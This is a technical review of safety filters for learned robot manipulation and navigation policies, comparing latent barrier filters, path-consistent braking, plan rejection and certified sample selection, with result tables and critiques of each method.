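(1 − γ)·L_l·d + γ·L_V·L_f·d,

because the two states are at most L_f·d apart one step later. In that case L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_l + γL_f·L_V, and solving for L_V gives the second term of the maximum. Solving requires dividing by 1 − γL_f, which is why this number must be positive.

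The condition is strict. With γ = 0.995, L_f must be below about 1.005, so a difference between two states may grow by at most 0.5% per step. At L_f = 1.004, the bound on L_V is 4.9 times L_l. Even the simple gripper above the table violates the condition if we measure its state in metres and metres per second, because a difference can grow by about 2.5% in a 50-millisecond step. Contact with objects can make differences grow much more. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in a latent space.

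The theorem's upper bound shows that a smooth margin leads to a smooth V. It does not prove the paper's claim that a smooth V requires a smooth margin. The theorem is best understood as a reason to try smoother margins.

### Two changes to the training

To smooth the margin, Nakamura and colleagues keep the safe and failed labels but add a gradient penalty. The penalty applies at random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states if the margin's slope there differs from a small target value. Another term pushes the average scores of safe and failed states apart, and a third keeps the signs correct. The margin then falls gradually from safe to failed states.

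In a simulated car test with two round obstacles, smoothing the margin reduced its largest change between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17, while the classification remained as accurate. The unfiltered car avoided collisions in 41% of 100 runs, and every filter with the smooth margin avoided them in all 100. When the barrier rule intervened, it changed the steering command by 1.1 rad/s on average, 45% less than the 2.0 rad/s for switching. The reduction is only 27% compared with switching on the original, abrupt margin, which changed the command by 1.5 rad/s and kept 97% of runs safe.

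The critic trains on an equal mix of imagined runs by the safety policy and the nominal policy. For the nominal policy's runs, the next action used in training also comes from that policy. The critic therefore partly learns what happens if the nominal policy continues, as Ahmed and Begum's Q does. This makes its scores more useful for actions near the nominal policy's proposals, but engineers may have to retrain the critic when they change that policy.

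Without the mixed data, the filter made the real arm move erratically, and the arm spilled sweets in 20% of trials in which it replayed a fixed, unsafe lift.

### Switching and smooth filtering on the real arm

The main experiment used a diffusion policy trained on 215 demonstrations, which deliberately included both safe grasps at the bag's open end and unsafe ones at its closed end. Nakamura and colleagues chose three starting arrangements and ran 20 trials of each filter from each one. The policy consistently acted unsafely from the first arrangement, acted safely from the second, and could attempt different grasps from the third.

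| Filter | Safe lifts, start 1 | Safe lifts, start 2 | Safe lifts, start 3 | All safe lifts | Spills | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) | 37 | 0 |
| Switching | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) | 0 | 37 |
| Barrier rule, abrupt margin | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) | 0 | 37 |
| LatentCBF | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 0 | 12 |

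Switching and LatentCBF both prevented every spill, but switching did not increase the number of safe lifts, while LatentCBF more than doubled it. Both filters used the same value function, so the difference comes from how they changed the actions. The third row shows that the barrier rule achieves little without the smooth margin.

The 80% figure depends on the choice of starting arrangements. All of the improvement came from the first and third, so a policy that usually begins in the second would gain little. If we treat the 60 trials as independent, the absence of spills is still compatible with a true spill rate of up to 6%.

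At run time, LatentCBF samples 7,600 actions, many of them between the nominal and safety policies' actions, scores them all with Q and picks the closest acceptable one. This takes about 10 milliseconds and does not involve following gradients. If the filter instead predicts the next latent state for every candidate, ten candidates take 41 milliseconds, and 50 exceed the memory of a 48-gigabyte graphics card.

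### What the cameras do not show

More recordings do not help if the sensors don't measure the quantity that determines safety. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. The filter failed in 17 of 20 trials with colour images alone, but never failed with an additional infrared camera.

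Colour images removed an estimated 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label, and infrared images removed 80%. A simple classifier using colour images was right 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was only 63%, so the 87% figure makes colour images look much more informative than they are.

In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A spill is easy to see, but the camera cannot show beforehand whether the bottle is full. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the model with colour images assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the action chunks that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

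Seo and colleagues' uncertainty measure may miss such cases. If half the recorded bottles were empty, every network can learn that tilting only sometimes causes a spill. The networks then all make the same broad prediction, and the measure is designed to subtract that kind of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues use the extra sensors during training to shape the latent state, even if only the colour camera is available later. For failures that remain hard to predict, they adjust the filter's caution according to how accurate the model's predictions are. Both remedies improved safety but made the filter more conservative.

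The encoder may discard information about a danger even when the camera shows it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much this loss forces a filter to refuse safe actions. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and calculate the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one, which they call the overlap. To avoid accepting any unsafe action in the data, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of the safe actions. For example, if 30 of 100 safe actions share cells with unsafe ones, the filter must refuse those 30.

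One study compared three ways of using safety labels in a visual navigation task: training a classifier on the finished world model, training the world model itself with the labels, and training a separate encoder for safety. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. At the same permitted rate of missed hazards, its filter also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

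Mootz and colleagues set their threshold on held-out unsafe actions, so it limits missed hazards, whereas Seo and colleagues' threshold limits false alarms. Limiting missed hazards to 5% requires at least 19 held-out unsafe actions, which must resemble the hazards the robot will meet. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines a latent filter with a method that adjusts the threshold during use. According to Mootz and colleagues, that method controls the long-run average error rate, not the probability of an error on a new action.

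### Data, labels and assumptions compared

The candy filter and the original filter for the bag of sweets represent the two ways of learning a safe set.

| Requirement | Set learned from run outcomes (candy) | Set computed in a world model (bag) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | about 500 simulated runs of one policy | 1,300 recordings of the real arm, 1,000 of them random movements |
| Examples of failure | about 40% of the runs, all simulated | 150 demonstrations with real spills, plus any in the random recordings |
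| Labels | one outcome per run, plus three computed scores | safe or failed for individual images |
| Knowledge of the scene | object positions and a list of good grasps | none beyond images and the arm's own readings |
| Later actions assumed | the nominal policy's | the best the safety policy can find |
| Meaning of "safe" | the task will succeed | the labelled harm is avoidable |

The world model avoids the need for a physics simulator, which helps with soft bags, liquids and other things that are hard to simulate, but the robot has to cause some failures in reality. That is acceptable with sweets but not with boiling water, for which engineers would need a harmless substitute that behaves the same way. Engineers must also train a new value function for every new constraint.

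Learning from run outcomes is simpler when a good simulator exists and the policy will not change. The label is easy to obtain, and the score relates directly to the task. By contrast, a world-model filter trained only to prevent spills or collisions would classify an arm that hovers above the candy forever as safe.

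## When a correction stops the policy from finishing

In the bag experiment, the switching filter prevented every spill but left the arm stalled in 37 of 60 runs. Filters with much simpler constraints can cause the same problem. In *Certify, Then Select*, Moroncelli and Roveda (2026) studied a simulated vehicle whose policy had learned to pass an obstacle on either side. They added a keep-out disc to one of the two routes, which had no such disc in the demonstrations. Without a filter, the vehicle entered the disc in half of the episodes. A barrier filter kept it out of the disc in every episode, but the vehicle stopped short of the goal in 20.5% of them.

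A planner that knew the map and the goal stalled in only 2% of episodes, so an open route usually existed. The policy had learned to take that route, but only from farther back. By the time the filter acted, the vehicle had committed to the blocked side, and the policy had no experience of going round from there. The vehicle stalled because of what its policy had not learned, unlike the arm in the earlier example, which is trapped by the shape of the flat box.

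Suppose an arm is carrying a can to a bin when a person reaches across the table. Engineers can respond in four ways:

- edit the action, so that the arm bends its path around the hand;
- keep the planned path and change only the timing, so that the arm waits for the hand to leave;
- draw several proposals from the policy and execute one that already avoids the hand;
- steer the robot back towards situations in the training data, where the policy can continue.

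### Editing the action

The barrier programme makes the smallest edit that satisfies the constraint. To measure its effect on the task, Moroncelli and Roveda used Can, a simulated task in which an arm moves a can to a bin. Their diffusion policy completed 56% of episodes without added constraints. They then added one of five constraints absent from the demonstrations: a moving obstacle, a faster one, a limit on average command effort, a ceiling with a wall, or a pillar. The policy alone broke the constraint in up to 73.5% of episodes, and the filter reduced this to at most 2.5%.

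Joint success with the filter ranged from 37% to 61%. The highest figure is no worse than the policy's 56% success rate without constraints, so a small detour seems to have little effect on this policy's success. The lowest figure came from the effort limit, under which the filter scales down whole chunks of commands.

Engineers can also edit a diffusion policy's action before denoising finishes, by pushing the partly denoised commands into the safe set or by searching for starting noise that leads to a safe action. On four of the five constraints, three such methods came within 8 percentage points of the plain filter. On the fifth, the effort limit, their results ranged from 26% to 51%.

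Corrections can do more damage when the robot has to keep its balance. In another simulation, a quadrotor had to avoid a no-fly zone. The filter kept it out in every episode, but the changes to its thrust made it crash in 56% of them. Joint success rose only from 36% to 44%.

Engineers are also adding correction layers to vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction as well as images. Moroncelli and Roveda list one such plug-in constraint layer, VLSA (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), among the filters that correct a proposed input. A large correction could likewise stop such a policy from finishing its task.

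### Keeping the path and changing the timing

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) use a path-consistent filter, which can slow or stop the arm but cannot move it off the path the policy planned.

1. The policy outputs a chunk of joint displacements, and the program adds them up to get a series of waypoints.
2. A planner computes the fastest motion through these waypoints that respects limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.
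3. The filter adds a stopping motion along the same path and computes the space that the arm would sweep.
4. It also computes every place that the person could reach in that time, allowing for sensor delay and measurement error.
5. If the arm can move a little farther and still stop safely, it continues. Otherwise it executes the last stopping motion that passed the check.

A safe stop is therefore always available, as long as the first stop was safe and the assumed limits on speed and error hold. Each check takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and the filter can run 1,000 times a second.

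This helps only if a slowed arm still looks familiar to the policy. The policies on the real robot received images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slowed arm looked much like a fast one in the same place. The simulated policy received positions from two successive time steps. A network can infer speed from these, so the policy may have been able to detect the braking.

The filter can enforce either of two rules. One requires the arm to stand still whenever contact is possible. The other permits contact below an energy limit, which Römer and colleagues set at 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could clamp, and 0.001 joules for an eye. With an effective mass of 3 kg, the arm would reach these limits at about 42, 10 and 2.6 cm/s.

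The success rates below are from 100 simulated runs per task, in which an object moved around the table. All three filters enforced the no-contact rule.

| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planner with safety check off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Path-consistent filter, one action at a time | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| Path-consistent filter, whole chunks | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |

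Römer and colleagues' main comparison is a 72% success rate against 4%, but the 72% comes from the rule that permits gentle contact. The figure directly comparable with the 4% is 69%. Braking lowered success by only about one percentage point, since the same planner reached 70% with the check off. The robot's standard controller averaged 91%, so the planner and its conversion to joint commands did reduce success, mostly on Square, a task that requires placing a part over a peg.

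The barrier filter's 4% is unlikely to be typical of filters that edit a policy's actions. Moroncelli and Roveda's barrier filter reached 47% to 61% on Can with obstacles, although the policy, the obstacles and the filter's design all differed.

The real-robot comparison is more informative. A Franka arm had to put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones from the same table. The arm succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with path-consistent filtering and 43% with a barrier filter. If the two filters performed equally well, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Römer and colleagues' plots of the gripper's paths show that the barrier filter often pushed the gripper outside the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy struggled to recover from there.

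Across this task and three other real-robot tests, the average task success rate was 79% without the path-consistent filter and 80% with it. Without the filter, the robot broke a constraint in every run, so the filter raised the rate of completing the task without a violation from 0% to 80%.

Waiting works only if the obstacle eventually moves. If somebody leaves a box on the planned path, the arm stops in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues designed the filter for moving obstacles and left replanning around static ones to future work.

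### Rejecting a plan and asking for another

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that either accepts the next part of a plan unchanged or rejects it. That part passes only if it is free of collisions and a separate planner finds a safe stop from its end. After a rejection, the robot follows the backup plan from the previous cycle while the policy makes a new proposal. A diffusion policy starts from new random noise each time, so a later proposal may pass. In one pick-and-place episode, the policy repeatedly proposed unsafe plans before it proposed one that led safely through a narrow gap.

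The collision check covers the whole motion between commands. For each short interval, the program bounds the angle of every joint and computes a volume guaranteed to contain the arm. On a real arm, filtering each plan took about 0.42 seconds, during which the robot executed the previous plan.

The simulated trials included two mazes and a cluttered pick-and-place task. ACT, in the last row, is another chunked imitation policy.

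| Task and policy | Success, alone | Joint success, alone | Joint success, with RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, diffusion | 100% | 15% | 97% |
| Large maze, diffusion | 100% | 15% | 95% |
| Pick-and-place, diffusion | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| Pick-and-place, ACT | 74% | 62% | 58% |

Jung and colleagues deliberately made the maze comparison hard for the unfiltered policy by adding a safety rule that its training data violated. The backup planner alone reached the goal safely in 58% and 49% of maze runs, so combining the policy and the planner worked better than using either alone.

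Pick-and-place results were mixed. The unfiltered policies had learned to push clutter aside, and episodes where they did so could count as ordinary successes but not joint successes. The filter raised the diffusion policy's joint success by 10 points but nearly doubled the number of steps in its episodes. Jung and colleagues tested eight versions of each of four policy set-ups, and the change in joint success ranged from −18 to +16 points.

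| Policy | Commands executed per plan | Average change in joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 8 | +9.3 points |
| Diffusion | 16 | +2.3 points |
| ACT | 8 | +2.0 points |
| ACT | 16 | −7.2 points |

Both kinds of policy did better with shorter commitments. One reason may be that a single bad command causes the whole segment to be rejected. If each command independently had a 97% chance of passing, 78% of eight-command segments would pass, but only 61% of sixteen-command ones.

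In *RAIL*, filtering lowered the diffusion policy's ordinary success rate from 78% to 68%, but the 78% included runs with collisions. Joint success, which requires finishing the task without a collision, rose. Römer and colleagues cite *RAIL* as evidence that filtering after the fact notably reduces task performance, which is true of ordinary success but not of joint success.

### Choosing among the policy's samples

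A filter can draw several proposals at once instead of waiting for a later one. Moroncelli and Roveda call their version CAST, for certified action selection at test time. It leaves the policy's weights unchanged and takes about 15 milliseconds per decision on the Can task.

1. The program starts the policy from eight different noise samples and gets eight action chunks.
2. It predicts the robot's path for each chunk and, in most tests, for a short braking or holding motion afterwards. The chunk receives a certificate if the predicted path satisfies the constraint with enough margin.
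3. Five small networks, called critics, estimate how likely each certified chunk is to lead to task success.
4. The robot executes the certified chunk with the highest average estimate. If no chunk has a certificate, it falls back on an edited action or a braking motion.

For an obstacle, the certificate requires

predicted clearance − robot error − obstacle error − reserve ≥ 0

at every predicted step. The reserve enforces a barrier condition for discrete steps. With a present clearance of 10 cm and α = 0.3, for example, it is 7 cm after one step and 4.9 cm after two. If the prediction errors stay within their margins, a certified chunk keeps the constraint however wrong the critics are.

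The method depends on finding at least one certified chunk. If β is the probability that a single sample passes, a batch of N independent samples contains a certified one with probability

1 − (1 − β)^N.

For β = 0.1 and N = 8, this is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The table shows how quickly the probability changes.

| Chance that one sample passes | 2 samples | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
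| 1% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| 10% | 19% | 57% | 97% |
| 30% | 51% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 75% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A Can episode has up to 75 decisions. Even if half of all samples passed, an episode of that length would have about a 25% chance of at least one empty batch, assuming independent batches. The fallback therefore matters even when an individual batch is rarely empty.

Selection also limits how far the robot's behaviour can move from the policy's. Compared with a policy that samples until it finds a certified chunk and executes that one, CAST can make any particular chunk at most Nβ / (1 − (1 − β)^N) times as likely, which is 1.4 times in the example with β = 0.1 and eight samples. A barrier edit, however, usually lands exactly on the boundary of the permitted set, where the policy samples with probability zero. The relative entropy that Moroncelli and Roveda use to measure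 distance from the policy is then infinite, even if the edit moves the gripper by a millimetre, so it does not show how much harm an edit does.

### Where CAST's gain comes from

The next table gives joint success on Can over 200 episodes per constraint. "First certified" executes the first sample that passes, without a critic. "Select, then filter" has the critics choose a sample, then edits it if necessary.

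| Constraint | Policy alone | Barrier filter | First certified | Select, then filter | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | 34% | 61% | 60% | 89% | 89% |
| Fast obstacle | 28% | 49% | 53% | 81% | 85% |
| Effort limit | 0% | 37% | 39% | 46% | 70% |
| Ceiling and wall | 8% | 47% | 47% | 72% | 79% |
| Pillar | 17% | 53% | 49% | 86% | 86% |

CAST reached 70% to 89% success, compared with 37% to 61% for the filter, and broke the constraint in at most 0.5% of episodes. But executing the first certified sample did only about as well as filtering. Most of the gain came from the critics, and it disappeared when Moroncelli and Roveda shuffled the critics' scores.

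Even without a constraint, using the critics to choose the best of eight samples raised task success from 56% to 91%. CAST's improvement over the filter is therefore mostly better task performance, not better enforcement of the constraint. The candy-arm trials could not separate these two effects.

Certifying chunks before ranking them matters when the filter would otherwise have to change the selected chunk a lot. In a separate set of runs under a tight effort limit, CAST reached 53% and select-then-filter reached 16%. Select-then-filter chose an energetic chunk that the critics had scored highly, and the filter then scaled it down to one they had never scored. When the filter only had to add a small detour around an obstacle, both orders reached 88% on six new layouts.

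The table's comparison is slightly unfair to the effort filter, which scored 37%, because the filter had to keep every chunk below the limit while CAST only had to keep the average below it. When both followed CAST's rule on another set of episodes, the filter reached 46% and CAST reached 71%.

### Certified now, stuck later

A certificate covers only one chunk and a short stop, so a certified move can still lead into a dead end. In the vehicle test, CAST reached 81% joint success but stalled in 15% of episodes. Select-then-filter reached 86% joint success, doing better because its edits sometimes slid the vehicle along the edge of the disc.

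Drawing more samples made the problem worse, cutting CAST's joint success to 37% with 256 samples and 14% with 1,024. The critics had learned which actions complete the task when there is no disc, so they could score the blocked route higher. Suppose each sample independently has a 50% chance of taking the open route and otherwise takes the blocked one, all samples pass the initial check, and the critics always score the blocked route higher. Executing one random sample would take the open route half the time. CAST with eight samples would take it only if all eight did, a probability of 0.5⁸, or 0.4%.

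Moroncelli and Roveda's extension, CAST-V, checks whether certified samples will remain available. For a candidate chunk, it does the following:

1. It predicts the state at the end of the chunk.
2. From there, it simulates four continuations. At each later decision, the policy draws four samples and the simulated robot executes the first certified one.
3. A continuation counts as viable if it finds a certified sample at each of the next eight decisions or reaches the goal first.
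4. If at least half of the continuations are viable, the candidate is acceptable.

The robot executes the acceptable chunk that the critics rank highest. If there is none, it executes the one with the most viable continuations.

The idea resembles the viability kernel, but the kernel allows any physically possible action, whereas CAST-V allows only actions that the policy samples. If W_ℓ(s) is the best achievable chance of finding certified samples for ℓ more decisions, then

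W_ℓ(s) = average over batches of [ max over certified aᵢ of W_(ℓ−1)(f(s, aᵢ)) ].

The maximum is zero for an empty batch, W₀ is 1, and reaching the goal counts as success. Drawing more samples increases this chance, but it can't produce an action that the policy never proposes. For example, a vehicle that could turn round will stay stuck, however many samples are drawn, if its policy never proposes turning round.

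CAST-V raised joint success on the vehicle task from 81% to 99% and reduced stalls to 0.4%. The gain depended on the length of the lookahead. Joint success stayed between 80% and 83% with one, two or four future decisions, and rose to 99% with eight, or 3.2 seconds. The shorter lookaheads ended before the vehicle had committed to a route.

On the quadrotor, CAST reached 68% and CAST-V 93%, compared with 44% for the barrier filter. Training the critics on randomly placed no-fly zones and giving them the zone's position raised CAST to 100%, because they could then identify which route would succeed.

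The lookahead increased the time per decision from 2.8 to 136 milliseconds on the quadrotor. On Can, it required a second copy of the simulator, set to the current state, which a real robot would not have. CAST-VL replaces these simulations with a network trained on 3,000 recorded episodes per policy to predict whether certified samples will remain available after each executed chunk. This version reached 95% on the vehicle and 98% on the quadrotor, and added almost no time per decision.

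### Where selection does not help

Choosing a certified chunk first may not help if the filter has to make only a small edit. On Square with an effort limit, select-then-filter was 4 percentage points better than CAST. There is also little to gain if the policy already succeeds. On Lift, every method that used the certificate completed 94% to 97% of episodes.

Choosing among a policy's samples helps little when they are nearly identical. Moroncelli and Roveda tested a camera-based Can policy and estimated that the best certified sample out of eight was only 1.3 percentage points better than the average one, compared with 5.1 points for the policy that received exact positions. With an obstacle 12 cm in radius, CAST reached 36% and the filter reached 33%.

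A large batch can also make the critics less reliable. On Can with an obstacle, joint success was 87% with two samples, 89% with four and 77% with 32. If the critics seriously misjudge 2% of certified chunks, a batch of eight certified chunks has a 15% chance of containing at least one misjudged chunk, and a batch of 32 has a 48% chance. Because CAST executes the highest-scoring chunk, it tends to pick those that the critics overrate. The gradient search on the candy arm has the same weakness.

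Sometimes hardly any samples pass. With a pillar in the insertion path on Square, no sample passed in 55.7% of batches, about as expected if each sample had a 7% chance of passing. Random scores worked as well as the critics in this setting. Under the quadrotor's tightest energy limit, CAST never succeeded, while reducing the thrust succeeded in 17% of episodes.

Keeping future options open can also reduce success when there is no dead end to avoid. On Can with a shifted pillar, CAST-V reduced joint success from 88% to 77% because it passed over chunks that made faster progress.

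### What a certificate covers

The guarantee applies only to chunks that have a certificate, and some fallback chunks have none. On Square, every CAST episode that broke the constraint had executed a fallback chunk without a certificate. None of the 554 episodes with only certified chunks broke it, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.7%.

Replacing uncertified edits with certified braking can also improve task success. In a test with a crossing pedestrian, it raised CAST's joint success from 60% to 81%. It did not make contacts less frequent, but with every controller they occurred only after the robot had stopped, and this kind of certificate cannot prevent a pedestrian from walking into a stationary robot.

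The prediction must also match the real motion. When Moroncelli and Roveda made the vehicle's actuators 30% weaker without updating the certificate, the vehicle broke the constraint in 38% of episodes under CAST with the worst of three policies, compared with 6.4% under CAST-V and 1.6% under CAST-VL. The same modelling error occurs with the gripper whose load reduces its braking power.

All of these tests took place in simulation, with geometric constraints or limits on effort. A program can calculate the distance to a disc or add up command effort, but it has no formula for predicting whether an arm will pick up a candy. A practical combination would use a geometric certificate to keep the arm away from a person's hand and a learned success score to rank the chunks that pass. A wrong score could then make the arm miss a candy, but it could not cause a collision with the hand as long as the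 certificate's predictions were accurate.

Selection would also need a policy that proposes several actions per observation, whereas Ahmed and Begum's filter assumes only one. Engineers would have to test on the task itself whether some proposals are better than others.

### Steering back towards the demonstrations

If the robot is already in an unfamiliar state, all the actions sampled from its policy may be poor. In *Latent Policy Barrier*, Sun and Song (2025) try to return the robot to a familiar state. They train a diffusion policy on expert demonstrations. They train a separate dynamics model on the same demonstrations and on runs by partly trained versions of the policy. These runs show how the scene responds to imperfect actions, and they don't need success labels.

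The policy's own image encoder turns each camera image into a latent state z. The filter measures how unfamiliar it is by the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated state:

δ(z) = ‖z − z_nearest‖².

If this distance exceeds a threshold, the filter intervenes while the policy is generating its next chunk. The dynamics model predicts the future latent state for the partly denoised action, and a gradient indicates how to change the action to bring the predicted state closer to the demonstrations. The filter makes these changes only in the last rounds of denoising, for example the last 10 of 100, when the action already has a clear shape.

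The published guidance formula subtracts the distance gradient from the estimated noise. The denoising program then subtracts that estimate from the action, so a positive guidance scale would increase the distance. Adding the gradient to the noise estimate instead gives the behaviour that Sun and Song describe, which suggests that the minus sign in the formula is a misprint.

They compared the method with retraining the policy on its own successful runs. The results below are from simulation. For every task except Libero-10, they used only 20% of the available demonstrations.

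| Task | Original policy | Retrained on successful runs | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| Tool-Hang | 27% | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| Libero-10 | 65% | 71% | 75% |

Retraining matched the filter on Square, but the filter was 4 to 10 points better on the other tasks. In a test on Tool-Hang, the filter's advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations increased. On a real belt-assembly task, the success rate rose from 55% to 75%, with 40 runs in each condition. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

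The method can also help when no object is visible. In a cup-arrangement task, the wrist camera initially saw neither the cup nor the saucer. The filter tilted the camera down until both came into view, and the policy finished the task. The pose-based candy filter has no gradient to follow in this situation.

Sun and Song say that their method corrects only short, local deviations. It also has no separate representation of harm, so if a new obstacle stands where the demonstrations passed, moving closer to the demonstrated states could lead the arm into it. Such a filter would also need a collision constraint.

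An earlier approach, described by Gao, Li and Figueroa (2024) in *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning*, moves the object instead. It assumes that a vision system can estimate the pose of each rigid object. The method marks several points on the object and fits a probability distribution to their positions in the demonstrations. If the object is in an unlikely place, the gradient of this distribution indicates where to move it.

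A second policy converts the desired object motion into robot commands. It learns from the same demonstrations, but with all positions measured relative to the object, so a grasp demonstrated on the right side of the table also works on the left. Once the object is back in a familiar area, the original policy takes over.

| Task, with the object in an unfamiliar area | Original policy | With object recovery |
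|---|---|---|
| Push-T, simulated | 10% | 93% |
| Square, simulated | 0% | 80% |
| Bottle, real | 0% | 70% |

The average rose by 77.7 percentage points to 81.0%. Gao and colleagues also recorded the recovery motions in the two simulated tasks and continued training the original policy on them. Without the recovery system, the retrained policy succeeded in 80% of Push-T runs and 76% of Square runs from the unfamiliar areas, and did at least as well as before in the familiar ones.
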